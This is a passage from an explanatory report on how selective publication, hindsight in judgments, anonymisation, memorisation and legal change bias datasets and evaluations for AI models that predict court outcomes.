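Clear cases tend to settle, so the cases that go to trial are mostly close ones. Priest and Klein predicted that claimants would win about half of trials if both sides had equal stakes and could predict the result very accurately. In that situation, the win rate in a corpus could not be used to estimate how many claims are justified.

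This prediction has not held up well, as Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies find win rates other than 50%. A better estimate of the American settlement rate is about two thirds, rather than the 99% that Priest and Klein assumed. They reasoned that only 1% of cases went to trial, but judges end many cases without a trial. In other countries the settlement rate is often 20% or lower. Where few cases settle, many clear cases must reach a judge, so settlement probably distorts a corpus less than it does in the United States.

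The distortion can also go in another direction. If defendants know more than claimants about what happened, those at fault tend to settle, and claimants win a smaller share of trials than they would if every case were tried. Studdert and Mello's study of medical malpractice claims fits this pattern. Experts read the files of settled and litigated claims and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. But a study of New York City cases in which lawyers worked for a share of the award found almost no difference between settlement amounts and the expected value of trial awards.

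Most of the evidence still supports Priest and Klein's basic point that the disputes judges decide are not a random sample of all disputes. But a developer can't assume that the bias moves every win rate towards 50%, or that it is equally strong in tenancy law and medical malpractice.

### The effect on the win rate

Selective publication can change the win rate again. Suppose courts decide 1,000 claims and claimants win 600 of them. The courts publish 1% of the wins and 3% of the losses, perhaps because judges find it more useful to explain why a claim fails. A corpus of the published decisions then contains 6 wins and 12 losses, so its win rate is 33%, compared with 60% for all decided claims.

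To get the general result, let $p$ be the true share of wins among decided cases, $a$ the publication rate for wins and $b$ the publication rate for losses. Out of $N$ decided cases, courts publish $Npa$ wins and $N(1-p)b$ losses. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of winning in the corpus:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b},$$

where $q$ is the share of wins in the corpus. The true odds in the example are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Multiplying them by one third gives 0.5, which is one win for every two losses.

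The size of the corpus does not affect this result. If the courts published ten times as many rulings of both kinds, claimants would still win 33% of the cases in the corpus. Even if the courts published every loss and half of the wins, which is 70% of all their decisions, the corpus would show a win rate of 43% instead of the true 60%. The Ministerium der Justiz Nordrhein-Westfalen told the state parliament that nobody can say in general what share of judgments would have to be public to make them useful for AI. One reason is that, in a large court system, a random 2% of decisions would give a better estimate of the win rate than 70% selected in this way.

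A model trained on the skewed corpus learns the wrong average success rate, so it would give a typical claim about a one in three chance of success instead of three in five. The usual test wouldn't reveal the error, because developers normally take the test set from the same corpus. A program that always predicted defeat would be right in 67% of the test cases but only 40% of real ones. A chatbot that searches the corpus can make the same mistake without being trained on it, by finding 18 rulings and reporting that claimants lost 12 of them.

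The formula also applies to the earlier filters. In the malpractice study, the ratio of the two trial rates is 10 to 23, or 0.43. If half of all claims involved an error, only 30% of the claims that went to trial would involve one. If the courts then published rulings on claims without an error three times as often as rulings on claims with one, the share of rulings in the corpus that involved an error would fall to 13%.

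### Correcting the win rate with weights

A developer who knows the two publication rates can correct for this distortion. In the example, courts published 1% of wins and 3% of losses, so each published win counts as 100 cases and each published loss as 33.3. These weights turn the 6 wins and 12 losses back into 600 and 400. The developer can also correct a finished model by multiplying its odds of a win by $b/a$, which is 3 here. An estimate of 50%, or odds of 1, then becomes odds of 3, or 75%.

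The result is unreliable if the corpus is small. With 7 published wins instead of 6, the weighted win rate would be 64%, and with 5 it would be 56%. A single unusual ruling would also count as 100 cases.

It is much harder to find out what share of wins and what share of losses a court publishes. North Rhine-Westphalia has no figure for the share of all its judgments that it publishes, let alone separate figures for wins and losses. Somebody would have to draw case files at random from a court's register, whether or not the rulings were published, and record who won. With 400 files, the estimated win rate would normally be within about 5 percentage points of the true one. The developer could then divide the published numbers of wins and losses by the estimated totals to get the two rates.

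Weights don't help if a court publishes nothing, because there are no cases to weight. Suppose two courts each decide half of a region's claims, and weighting gives a win rate of 60% for the one that publishes. Claimants at the other court might win all their cases or none, so the win rate for the region could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Developers can only narrow this range by assuming that the two courts are alike, which is a fair guess for neighbouring local courts with similar cases. It would be a poor guess that the Federal Constitutional Court's unpublished rejections are like its published ones, because the published ones are those its justices chose to explain.

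### What a model learns about the facts of a case

Many developers care less about the average success rate than about what makes a claim succeed. Selective publication can also distort a model's estimate of that, if publication depends on both the outcome and the facts.

Suppose 1,000 claimants submit an expert's report and another 1,000 don't. In both groups 600 win, so the report makes no difference. The court publishes 1% of the decisions in cases without a report, whoever won. In cases with a report, it publishes 1% of the wins and 3% of the losses, because judges find it more interesting when a claimant loses despite having an expert.

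| | Published wins | Published losses | Win rate in the corpus | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a report | 6 | 12 | 33% | 60% |
| Without a report | 6 | 4 | 60% | 60% |

A model trained on these 28 decisions would learn that an expert's report cuts the chance of winning almost in half, and a tool built on it might advise claimants not to get one.

Correcting only for the outcome would leave the false effect in place. Across both groups, the court published 1% of the wins and 2% of the losses, so the developer would count each published win as 100 cases and each published loss as 50. This would give the correct overall win rate of 60%, but the model would still estimate 50% with a report and 75% without one. To remove the false effect, the developer would need separate publication rates for wins and losses in each group. A model that reads whole judgments can pick up on thousands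 of details, and nobody could estimate these rates for all of them.

Some kinds of selection do less damage. If losses are three times as likely as wins to enter the corpus in every group, the odds of winning are too low by the same factor everywhere, so odds ratios between groups remain correct. If a court publishes more cases of one type regardless of who won, the win rate within each type is right and only the mix of types is wrong. But judges often choose which rulings to publish based on qualities that no dataset records, such as how well the lawyers argued, and these may also affect who wins.

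In a 1982 study, Feild and Holley used 66 discrimination cases with written opinions to test whether the way employers assess their staff affects who wins in court. They concluded that five characteristics of the assessments did. Siegelman and Donohue argue that the study's statistical method is invalid if publication depends on both the assessments and the outcome. This doesn't prove that the five findings are wrong, but an employer who changed its procedures because of them might be responding to what affects publication rather than what affects who wins.

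### Published and unpublished cases compared

To measure the differences, researchers need information about cases missing from the databases. US federal courts make this easier than most, because they keep a public list of every case filed.

Siegelman and Donohue searched LEXIS for the case numbers of all 4,310 employment discrimination cases filed in the federal district court in Chicago between July 1972 and December 1986. They found an opinion for 867 cases (20.1%). They then drew random samples of cases with and without a published opinion and read the original court files.

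| | With a published opinion | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 35% | 68% |
| Claimant won, as a share of cases one side won | 12.9% (9 of 70) | 3.3% (1 of 30) |
| Certified as a class action | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| Alleged age discrimination | 25.4% | 6.7% |
| Alleged race discrimination | 48.2% | 63.8% |
| Average award per claimant | $47,907 | $12,375 |
| Average thickness of the file | 5.2 inches | 2.0 inches |

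The published cases were larger, more complicated and more often about newer law. The difference in settlements is large and based on more than 100 cases in each group. The average awards are less certain because only 15 published and 18 unpublished cases had usable figures.

The difference in win rates is large but not statistically significant. Scaled up to all 4,310 cases, the samples suggest that about two thirds of the claimants' wins had a published opinion, compared with about a third of their losses. The odds of winning would then be about twice as high in the corpus as across all the cases. However, this estimate depends heavily on the single unpublished win in the sample, and wins may be no more likely than losses to have a published opinion.

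Other studies also differ on the direction of the bias. *Invisible Adjudication in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Kagan, Gill and Marouf, 2018) cites research suggesting that judges are more likely to publish asylum decisions when they rule for the applicant, but also research that found no link in labour cases between publication and whether the employer or the union won. Siegelman and Donohue mention evidence that trial judges publish more often when they end a case than when they let it continue, which would tilt published decisions towards defendants. A developer therefore can't apply a correction from one area of law to another.

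The chance of publication also varied widely by district. Among seven federal districts, Manhattan's accounted for 22.4% of closed civil cases but 38.5% of published opinions. The southern districts published much less, so an earlier study based on published opinions underestimated discrimination litigation in the South.

These cases are around 40 to 50 years old, and databases have grown since. In Chicago, LEXIS had opinions for 6% of the cases filed in 1974 and 27% of those filed in 1986. But three decades after the study, Boyd, Kim and Schlanger still concluded in *Mapping the Iceberg* that published opinions alone are a particularly poor basis for studying federal trial courts.

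### Appeals missing from American databases

Lawyers long assumed that databases included nearly all decisions of the federal courts of appeals. These courts call almost 90% of their decisions "unpublished", but this mainly means that the decisions aren't binding in later cases. Commercial databases carry many of these unpublished decisions.

Kagan and colleagues found gaps in the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, while researching something else. They had drawn 1,646 immigration cases at random from PACER, the courts' electronic filing system, and then looked up those that the courts had decided. Westlaw had almost none of the unpublished decisions. Lexis had more, but lacked nearly half of those from the Ninth Circuit, the regional court with the most immigration cases. PACER couldn't make up for the missing decisions because many of its documents were locked and it has no full-text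 search.

*Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) extended the question to all kinds of appeals. In the year to September 2017, twelve courts of appeals reported 34,045 decisions on the merits, while each of the three big commercial databases returned fewer than 25,000 documents. So about 27% of the decisions were missing, and probably more, because the documents included duplicates and procedural orders.

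For the next year, Lexis returned 33,528 documents against 31,408 decisions reported by the courts, but coverage varied widely by circuit. Lexis had 11,546 documents for the Ninth Circuit, which had reported only 7,386 decisions, and 334 for the First Circuit, which had reported 760. More than half of a court's decisions can therefore be missing even when the national total exceeds 100%.

Rantanen, in *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, points out that McAlister's count relies on summary tables and omits the Federal Circuit. The count also compares totals, so it can't be used to tell whether the missing decisions ended differently. However, McAlister finds that appeals by prisoners, other criminal defendants, noncitizens and people without a lawyer seem to be overrepresented among them. McAlister (2023) adds that the courts' free websites lack thousands of decisions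 a year on appeals by people without a lawyer, and that these never reach a usable database. A tool meant to help people who can't afford a lawyer would therefore have the least data on them.

The databases lack some final decisions because certain courts issue them as "judgments" instead of "opinions", which keeps them off the free websites that supply the texts. A corpus with nearly three quarters of all decided appeals would still be excellent by German standards.

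### Coverage in other countries

French law goes further than German law by requiring publication of all decisions of the ordinary courts. Publication was still incomplete when Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) collected rulings from Judilibre, the justice ministry's open database, for *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*. In July 2025, nine years after the duty became law, only 86 of the 164 first-instance civil courts had published anything, and nothing dated from before December 2023.

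A French developer therefore has no data on 78 courts, and weighting the available rulings differently cannot make up for that. For the other 86, Floro and colleagues collected 182,155 rulings with usable reasons, covering 20 months. That is almost four times the number labelled as coming from German local and regional courts in the whole Open Legal Data corpus. They chose first-instance courts partly because these publish more than appeal courts in France, whereas the opposite is true in Germany. This makes the French data a much better source on ordinary disputes than the German data, at least for the places it covers.

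In 2016, van Opijnen, Peruginelli and colleagues surveyed the EU's member states for *Online Publication of Court Decisions in Europe* (2017) and found that a gap between publication rules and practice was already common. Italy's rules called for publication by default at every level, but most of its courts received the lowest of four marks for what they put online. In more than half of the member states, the lower courts published either nothing or no substantial selection of their decisions. The United Kingdom, then still a member, had no framework for deciding what to publish. Its Supreme Court published nearly everything, but its appeal courts received the second-lowest mark and its first-instance courts the lowest.

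These marks are too coarse to use as publication rates. Germany's lower courts received the second-highest mark, although its regional courts publish only about 1.3% of their civil decisions. The Baltic states, Romania, Bulgaria and Slovakia did best, with nearly complete publication even at first instance. Developers might find a more representative corpus there than in the larger countries.

China has by far the largest collection of court decisions. According to Wu and Yang's *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, the Supreme People's Court has required courts to upload their decisions to a central website since 2014, and the site held more than 166 million by July 2026. They also report that courts differ enormously in how much they upload, so a model trained on the whole site would learn most from the courts that upload most.

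Chinese decisions can also disappear after publication. Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) studied the deletion of criminal cases in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, using their own copy of all 42 million cases made public between January 2014 and September 2018. The summary page of the group's current project, China Data Lab's *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, reports that whole categories of cases have vanished since 2021. Developers who download the site a few years apart can therefore get different samples of the same courts. Deletions of criminal cases matter particularly because researchers have used millions of criminal cases to train models that predict charges and prison terms.

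### Whether published cases are enough to learn the law

Lawyers might reply that a model should learn the law, and that published decisions are the right material for that. For legal rules, this is a good argument. The Ninth Circuit, for example, designates a decision for publication if it establishes, changes or clarifies a rule, or draws attention to an overlooked one. German courts also look for rulings of wider interest when choosing what to publish. Someone who wants to know what the law requires is better off reading 100 such decisions than 100 drawn at random.

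Courts leave some important rulings unpublished. McAlister describes the case of Antonio Jones, a prisoner who said that an officer had repeatedly pepper-sprayed him while he sat on the ground in full restraints. In 2017 the First Circuit ruled that a jury could find the officer liable. The ruling relied on decisions from other circuits and arguably made new law in the First Circuit, but none of the three commercial databases had it. Lawyers for other prisoners could hardly have found it, and a model trained on those databases could hardly have learned from it.

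The published record might also contain too many eccentric rulings. Siegelman and Donohue suspected that trial judges are keen to publish decisions that break new ground, and that higher courts soon overturn most of these. However, they cite a study that found published rulings fared only slightly worse on appeal than unpublished ones, so this is probably a minor problem.

Kagan and colleagues observe that a lawyer can use precedents to explain how legal doctrine applies to a client's case, but that answering "Am I likely to win?" requires knowing how judges behave in similar cases, most of which never become precedents. One study of appeal decisions concluded that women win more than half of their discrimination cases, although claimants in employment discrimination cases won closer to 20% of the time in the federal trial courts. The sociologist who wrote it knew that the appeals were not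 a random sample but still drew general conclusions from them. A chatbot user is even less likely to notice that such cases are unrepresentative.

A program that sorts incoming claims or drafts simple orders needs data on the routine cases that courts handle every day, including claims that are later dropped. In the Chicago samples, claimants dropped about 11% of the cases without a published opinion but only 4% of those with one. A model trained on published opinions would be given few dropped cases and many large, complicated ones, and might treat a simple claim as a difficult one.

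Routine rulings also give many rules their practical meaning. A model can learn from any textbook that a tenant may pay less rent for a flat with mould. To estimate how much less, it needs examples of what judges usually allow for a damp bedroom or a black patch behind a wardrobe, and most of those are in hundreds of local court rulings that nobody thought worth publishing. The Cologne tenant knew the rule but withheld too much. If courts mainly publish cases with unusually large reductions, a chatbot trained on those cases will encourage other tenants to withhold too much as well.

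## Judgments written after the outcome is known

Even if courts published every mould ruling, a model trained on them would learn from texts that judges wrote after deciding who won. Suppose the Cologne tenant had complained about mould, a draughty window and a noisy lift. If only the mould justified a lower rent, the judge would have had little reason to spend more than half a sentence on the lift. A developer who downloads the judgment gets the judge's account of a decided dispute, but the tenant in Leipzig can only describe one that has just begun.

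### How a judge arrives at the facts

Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that the facts in a judgment can differ considerably from what anyone knew beforehand. Each side changes its account in response to the other's, and witnesses may say new things at the hearing. Where the parties disagree, the court decides what happened. It then mentions only the facts that matter under the rules it considers relevant. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) adds that the facts usually become final only when the judge reaches a judgment, so nobody could have used them to predict it.

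German facts sections may be less affected than most, because they use indirect speech to mark what a party merely claimed. But the judge still chooses which claims to include and how much space to give them. Many orders also mix the facts into the reasons rather than stating them separately.

Researchers have a practical reason for using the facts anyway. Clerks at Swiss courts told Niklaus and colleagues that the facts take about 10% of the time needed to draft a decision and the legal reasoning about 85%, although in criminal cases the shares are 45% and 50%. A model that needed the reasoning as input could be used only after most of the work was done. The facts are also the part of a judgment most like an ordinary description of a case. But they become more general and condensed at each level of appeal, so a high court's version is especially far from what the parties first told their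 lawyers.

Outcome classification means inferring a case's result from a text written after the decision, while outcome forecasting means predicting it from material available before the decision. Many papers call both "prediction". A lawyer who wants to know how a decided case ended can read the judgment, but classification is still useful for research, for example to find out which facts tend to accompany a successful claim. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) emphasises that the available documents determine which task is possible. For most courts, only the judgments are available.

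### How the answer gets into the input

Leakage is information in the input that reveals the answer and would be missing in real use. It is explicit if the text states the result, for example when a summary of the facts mentions that "the claim for unfair dismissal was struck out". In the crudest cases, researchers give the model the whole judgment, including the verdict. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) criticises this practice and notes that such studies provide no evidence of how useful AI would be for real predictions.

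A keyword search can detect explicit leakage. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested nine language models on decisions from five countries. One task was to decide whether a Dutch document was a judgment or an advisory opinion. Searching the first 1,500 characters for the names of the possible answers was right 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the more common answer. When Ovcharov replaced these names with a neutral marker, the search's accuracy fell to 51%, and that of one model, Qwen3 32B, fell from 99.8% to 52.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy barely changed, but the models that stayed accurate could still use the name of the office that writes all the advisory opinions.

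This example concerns the type of document, but a developer could run the same check on outcomes. If a search for the words "dismissed" and "succeeds" does nearly as well as the model, the test is little evidence of the model's ability to forecast.

Implicit leakage is harder to find. A judge may write that evidence was "not accepted" or that a party "failed to establish" something, which suggests the result without stating it. A neutral sentence can also suggest the result, and searching for a list of suspicious words would miss it. If the Cologne judge had written that the tenant noticed the mould in January and reported it in March, the delay would probably have mattered to the outcome, because otherwise the judge could have left it out.

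Some facts sections reveal very little about the outcome. Ovcharov also asked the models to predict the outcomes of French cases from the facts alone, with seven possible answers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, was right in 44% of cases, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common outcome. The keyword search found nothing useful. Most of these cases came from the Cour de cassation, France's highest ordinary court, which reviews how lower courts applied the law and doesn't reopen the facts. Facts sections from such a court leak less about the outcome, but they are also a poor basis for predicting it.

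### Early results from the European Court of Human Rights

Much of the early research used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against states. The researchers relied on word counts and early language models, so their scores don't show what current models can do. But the same flaws in the experiments would mislead a developer just as easily today.

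*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) reported an average accuracy of 79% on 584 cases, split equally between violations and non-violations. It concluded that the facts of a case were the most important factor in predicting its outcome. But the same pattern would appear if the original facts had mattered less and judges had written their account of them to fit the outcome.

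O'Sullivan and Beel (2019) pointed out in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* that only 80 of the 584 cases in the sample concerned the right to a fair trial, although most of the court's judgments involve that right. Medvedeva and other researchers later found that some of the input contained the court's own arguments, which referred to the outcome.

Balancing the two outcomes also made the test unlike the court's real work, because the court finds a violation in most of its judgments. O'Sullivan and Beel tested their own models on cases with the usual proportions of outcomes. The models were correct 68.83% of the time, but a rule that always predicted the most common past outcome for each right was correct 86.68% of the time. That doesn't make the rule a better tool, because in fair-trial cases, for example, it always predicts a violation and so never identifies a complaint that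 will fail.

*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) compared classification and forecasting directly. When the Strasbourg court sends a complaint to the accused government for a reply, it publishes a summary of the applicant's account and the court's questions to the government, often years before the judgment. The researchers trained one version of each model on these early summaries and another on the facts in the final judgments from the same cases. The table gives the macro-F1 scores of H-BERT, a language model adapted to long documents.

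| Year of the test cases | Facts from the final judgment | Summary from before the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Medvedeva and McBride quote the 2019 scores, which show the largest drop. In the three years before, the drop was still large, at 16 to 18 points. In 2020 it disappeared because classification suddenly became much worse. The researchers checked the length of the cases, their vocabulary, the countries involved and the court's policies, but found no explanation.

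Leakage probably explains only part of the drop. The early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also draws on the government's reply and the court's investigation. A model that uses the summary therefore lacks legitimate information as well as hints about the outcome. Length doesn't explain the difference, because a simpler model did about as well after the researchers cut the final facts to the length of the summaries.

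The summaries also exist only for complaints that the court has taken up, so a model that takes them as input can't help someone decide whether to complain.

### Forecasts from real case files

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that only 12 used suitable data. Some of the others reported accuracies of 98% or 99%. Only one of the studies that forecast from text available before the decision exceeded 70%. In their view, researchers may train a model on judgments as long as they test it on material from before the decision.

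In one of the suitable studies, Waltl and colleagues (2017) tried to forecast the outcomes of German tax appeals from the lower courts' decisions and reached an F1 score of 0.57. This method avoids the problem of hindsight because the lower court's ruling exists before the appeal. But it needs both rulings, and German courts of first instance publish few of theirs. It also covers only disputes that were appealed.

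A much larger test comes from the United States, where researchers can buy court filings in bulk. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) used 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 states. After each filing, the researchers' model estimated whether the claimant would win, lose or settle. They removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything else filed that day or later. They took the features describing similar cases, judges and law firms only from cases that had ended before the case being predicted began.

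The model was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it did so for only about one document in twenty. For cases of a given length, the forecasts didn't become more certain as more documents arrived. The 61% accuracy across three outcomes is a much better guide to what a lawyer could expect before a case ends than the 79% accuracy across two, although the figures aren't directly comparable.

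### The UK Employment Tribunal study

Most researchers can't get such files and have to use judgments. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, July 2026) tested how much this inflates a model's score. The researchers used decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One judgment often deals with several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid holiday, so they divided 13,253 judgments into 33,158 claims and predicted the outcome of each.

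For each claim, the models received a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts, about 80 tokens long. Language models had extracted both from the judgment, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summary. A language model also labelled the 32,030 training claims as win, loss or other. A human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims after reading the full judgments. All claims from the same judgment went into the same part of the data, so no model was tested on a claim from a judgment it had seen in training.

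Two PhD students in employment law predicted the test claims from the same short texts. Their macro-F1 was about 51 on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model, which is fairly simple and counts three-word phrases, scored 62.27. The language model DeepSeek scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. These results don't show that software forecasts better than lawyers, because the students were meant to spend about a minute and a half on each claim and had none of the documents that a lawyer would read, while the best model was trained on 32,030 labelled claims.

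The students also marked texts that revealed the outcome, and 289 claims (25.6% of the test set) were marked by at least one student. Most of the trained models did better on these claims than on the rest. The exception was a model that counts single words and so can't detect a phrase like "was unfairly dismissed". The students were told to mark a text only if it stated the outcome explicitly, so the unmarked claims probably contain subtler hints and the true effect of leakage may be larger.

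The researchers then had DeepSeek sort the best model's 5,000 three-word phrases. DeepSeek flagged 200 of these phrases (4%), including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend", as revealing the outcome. The researchers ran three experiments to test how much the best model depended on the flagged phrases.

| Version of the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model, all phrases | 62.27 |
| Trained only on the 200 suspect phrases | 56.07 |
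| Original model, suspect phrases removed from the test texts | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the suspect phrases | 61.62 |

With the 200 phrases alone, the model scored higher than the two students. Always answering "loss" would score only about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. A high score can therefore come largely from how judges describe a case after deciding it. Removing the phrases from the test texts also lowered the original model's score by 1.42 points, so it was using them.

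The retrained model's score limits this criticism. If the original model had depended entirely on the suspect phrases, retraining without them should have lowered its score sharply, but the score fell by only 0.65 points. The phrases alone are enough for a fairly good score, but the rest of the text supports nearly the same predictions. Developers therefore have no reason to discard every model trained on judgments. The differences of 0.65 and 1.42 points are also small for a test of 1,128 claims and might change with a different sample.

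However, the retrained model's remaining clues may include leakage that DeepSeek did not flag. To check DeepSeek's labels, a law professor and a law PhD candidate each judged the same 30 phrases without seeing them. The two reviewers agreed on 73% of the phrases. DeepSeek's labels matched the PhD candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%. DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30 phrases, so labeling every phrase as leakage would also have matched its labels 67% of the time.

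The list of 200 phrases is therefore rough, and some of them may not leak the outcome. For example, the model associates "unauthorised deduction from" with winning. This resembles the name of a common type of wage claim, and a lawyer would know the type of claim before filing it. If such claims often succeed, the phrase is a legitimate clue, and the score of 56.07 overstates what leakage alone can achieve. If the list omits phrases that do reveal the outcome, the retrained model will seem less reliant on leakage than it is.

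Removing phrases also can't undo the judge's choice of facts. To find out how well the retrained model forecasts, researchers would have to test it on the forms in which workers and employers first set out their cases, and these are largely inaccessible. The score of 61.62 is best read as a measure of how well the model classifies cases once the most obvious hints of the outcome are removed.

A Japanese dataset reduces the problem in a different way. Yamada, Tokunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Japanese Tort-case Dataset for Rationale-supported Legal Judgment Prediction*, had 41 people with legal training mark up 3,477 judgments. Their models receive only the undisputed facts and both sides' arguments, taken from outside the section with the court's decision, which keeps the court's findings out of the input. German judgments, with their separate versions of the facts, would suit this method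 well. However, the arguments still come from the judge's account of them. The annotators also read the whole judgment before picking the arguments relevant to the decision, so they too made their selection knowing the outcome.

### Details lost through anonymisation

Judgments contain too much information about the outcome, and they sometimes omit useful details about the parties. A tenants' lawyer in Cologne may know that a landlord has lost five cases about the same building, but a model can't connect those rulings once the courts have removed the name and address. Better anonymisation software would remove such details more consistently, but it wouldn't prevent this loss of information.

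Earlier researchers removed names and places from Strasbourg judgments to stop their models from relying on demographic details. Medvedeva and colleagues kept the names and places because, they argue, some countries are notorious for violating particular rights and the judges know this too. They find removal understandable for a system that makes decisions, but they think a forecast benefits from the information.

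The judge's identity may also matter. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Models trained on a single judge's rulings reached F1 scores of up to 92.85, compared with 82.63 for a general model trained on at least 20 times as much data. But the highest score comes from the best of several models, and a judge who nearly always chooses the same parent is easy to predict.

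French law gives judges unusual freedom in custody disputes because it lists factors to consider without specifying their weight. In the American lawsuits that Lera and colleagues studied, by contrast, information about judges and law firms added little to the model's predictions once it had the case file and the results of similar cases. Hiding the judge's name therefore probably removes more useful information in custody disputes than in routine claims for money.

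Zambrano replaced the judges' names with pseudonyms to comply with French privacy law. Courts could also do this for parties, giving a landlord the same code in every ruling. This would keep the five cases linked, but it would also make the landlord easier to identify, because a reader who recognised one case could find the others.

### Models that have already read the test cases

A language model's training data may include a published judgment or a news report about it. If a researcher later tests the model on that case, the model might reproduce the memorized result instead of predicting it. Removing the outcome from the input doesn't prevent this, because the outcome was already in the training data.

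Research outside law shows that the effect can be large. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested language models on forecasting questions and found them 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on events from before their training data ended. Some of the older questions may have been easier. But *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asked a model what it recalled about companies' results, and its recall fell sharply for dates after its training data ended.

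The legal evidence is more reassuring so far. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) used passages from American judgments and replaced all case names and citations with invented ones. The models designed to choose between fixed answers lost only 0.5 to 2.2 points of accuracy, although many models had retained a good deal of the case law. Ovcharov compared decisions dated up to 2023 with decisions from 2025 onwards. All nine models scored 0.3 to 3.0 points lower on the newer ones. If the models had been relying on memory, the two whose training had ended before 2025 should have shown an unusually large drop, but they did not.

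These tests only partly settle the question for outcome prediction. A model can identify a document's type from its text, so memory of the case adds little. Memory would help much more in predicting who won from an incomplete account of the facts. It is also likely to matter more for a famous ruling of the Constitutional Court than for the Cologne mould case, which few people have written about.

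The simplest precaution is to test a model on cases that courts decided after its training ended, with web search switched off so it can't look up the result. Another is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date, as *DatedGPT* (2026) does for financial forecasts. *DatedGPT* trains each version from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, far too few to match the strongest current models.

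### Law that changes after the training period

A model trained on past decisions can also be less accurate on recent ones. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested this on about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from before the war (2008–2013), after Russia annexed Crimea (2014–2021) and during the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). Models trained on the oldest decisions lost between 11.2 and 27.2 points of macro-F1 on the newest. The largest drop was from 68.2 to 41.0.

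War is an extreme case, and new law explains only part of the drop. Ukraine also lost courts in occupied territory, and the kinds of cases changed. Ovcharov's samples also differ in their share of dismissed claims, which is 22% among the oldest decisions and a third among the newest. A model trained on the old decisions would therefore predict too few dismissals even if the law had stayed the same.

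The loss was much smaller in the other direction. General-purpose models trained on the newest decisions did better on pre-war cases than on cases from their own period. Ovcharov suggests that new law mostly adds to old law, so recent judgments still contain many of the earlier rules. Training these models on the three periods in chronological order added 16.5 to 19.0 points on the newest cases without any loss on the oldest, whereas the reverse order made them worse on the newest.

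Training in date order doesn't always help, though. *ChronosLex* (2024) tried it on six legal datasets and found that it helped on three, but on others it made models rely too heavily on recent data. A German developer would be sensible to retrain regularly and compare the new version with the old one on the latest cases.

### Splitting the data by date

A developer can discover much of this loss before users do by training the model on older cases and testing it on newer ones. Suppose the mould rulings run from 2015 to 2025. If the developer splits them at random, the model trains on rulings from the same months as the test cases, and a change in the law in 2023 hardly affects its score. If the model trains on rulings up to 2022 and is tested on those from 2023 onwards, the score will show how badly it performs after the change.

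The date used to sort cases also matters. Lera and colleagues used the day each case began, while Medvedeva and colleagues used the year of the judgment. A 2025 ruling may concern a flat that the tenant left in 2021, when older rules applied. For a tool that advises people at the start of a dispute, the filing date is closer to real use, but it can be hard to find in German judgments.

Splitting the data by date doesn't remove hindsight from the text. The Strasbourg model that scored 0.92 was trained only on judgments up to 2018 and tested on judgments from 2019, but the facts still came from finished judgments. The split also can't restore unpublished cases, which are missing from both parts of the data. And it controls only the cases that the developer uses for training, so a language model underlying the system may have been trained on the test judgments years earlier.

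A split by date also can't reveal a change that hasn't happened yet. A model trained on rulings up to 2024 could have done very well on those from 2025 and still have missed the new limit for the local courts in January 2026.

The most convincing test is to make forecasts before the courts rule. O'Sullivan and Beel describe how researchers did this for the US Supreme Court's 2002 term, training their model before the term began and checking its predictions as the rulings arrived. A German developer could collect tenants' claims and landlords' replies as lawyers file them, record a forecast for each case and later compare it with the result. The facts would then be free of hindsight, the model could not have memorised the outcomes, and the test would include disputes that end without a published ruling.

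## Errors and uncertainty in outcome labels

To score a forecast, a developer needs a label for what the court decided. Hundreds of thousands of rulings are too many to label by hand, so most developers use a program, which makes mistakes. Some disputes end without a ruling, and even a careful reader can't find the right label for those because nobody knows what a court would have decided.

### Four ways to extract an outcome

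The simplest way to label outcomes is with a list of text patterns. *NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* (2024), which presents a dataset of Indian judgments, uses the last 750 words of each document, where judges usually state the result. The program searches near words such as "appeal" or "petition" and labels "allowed" or "granted" as a win and "dismissed" or "rejected" as a loss. If "no" or "not" is nearby, it reverses the label, so "No appeal is allowed" becomes a loss. The word "partly" marks a mixed result. The program would have to search the beginning of a German judgment instead, because the Tenor (the operative part) comes first.

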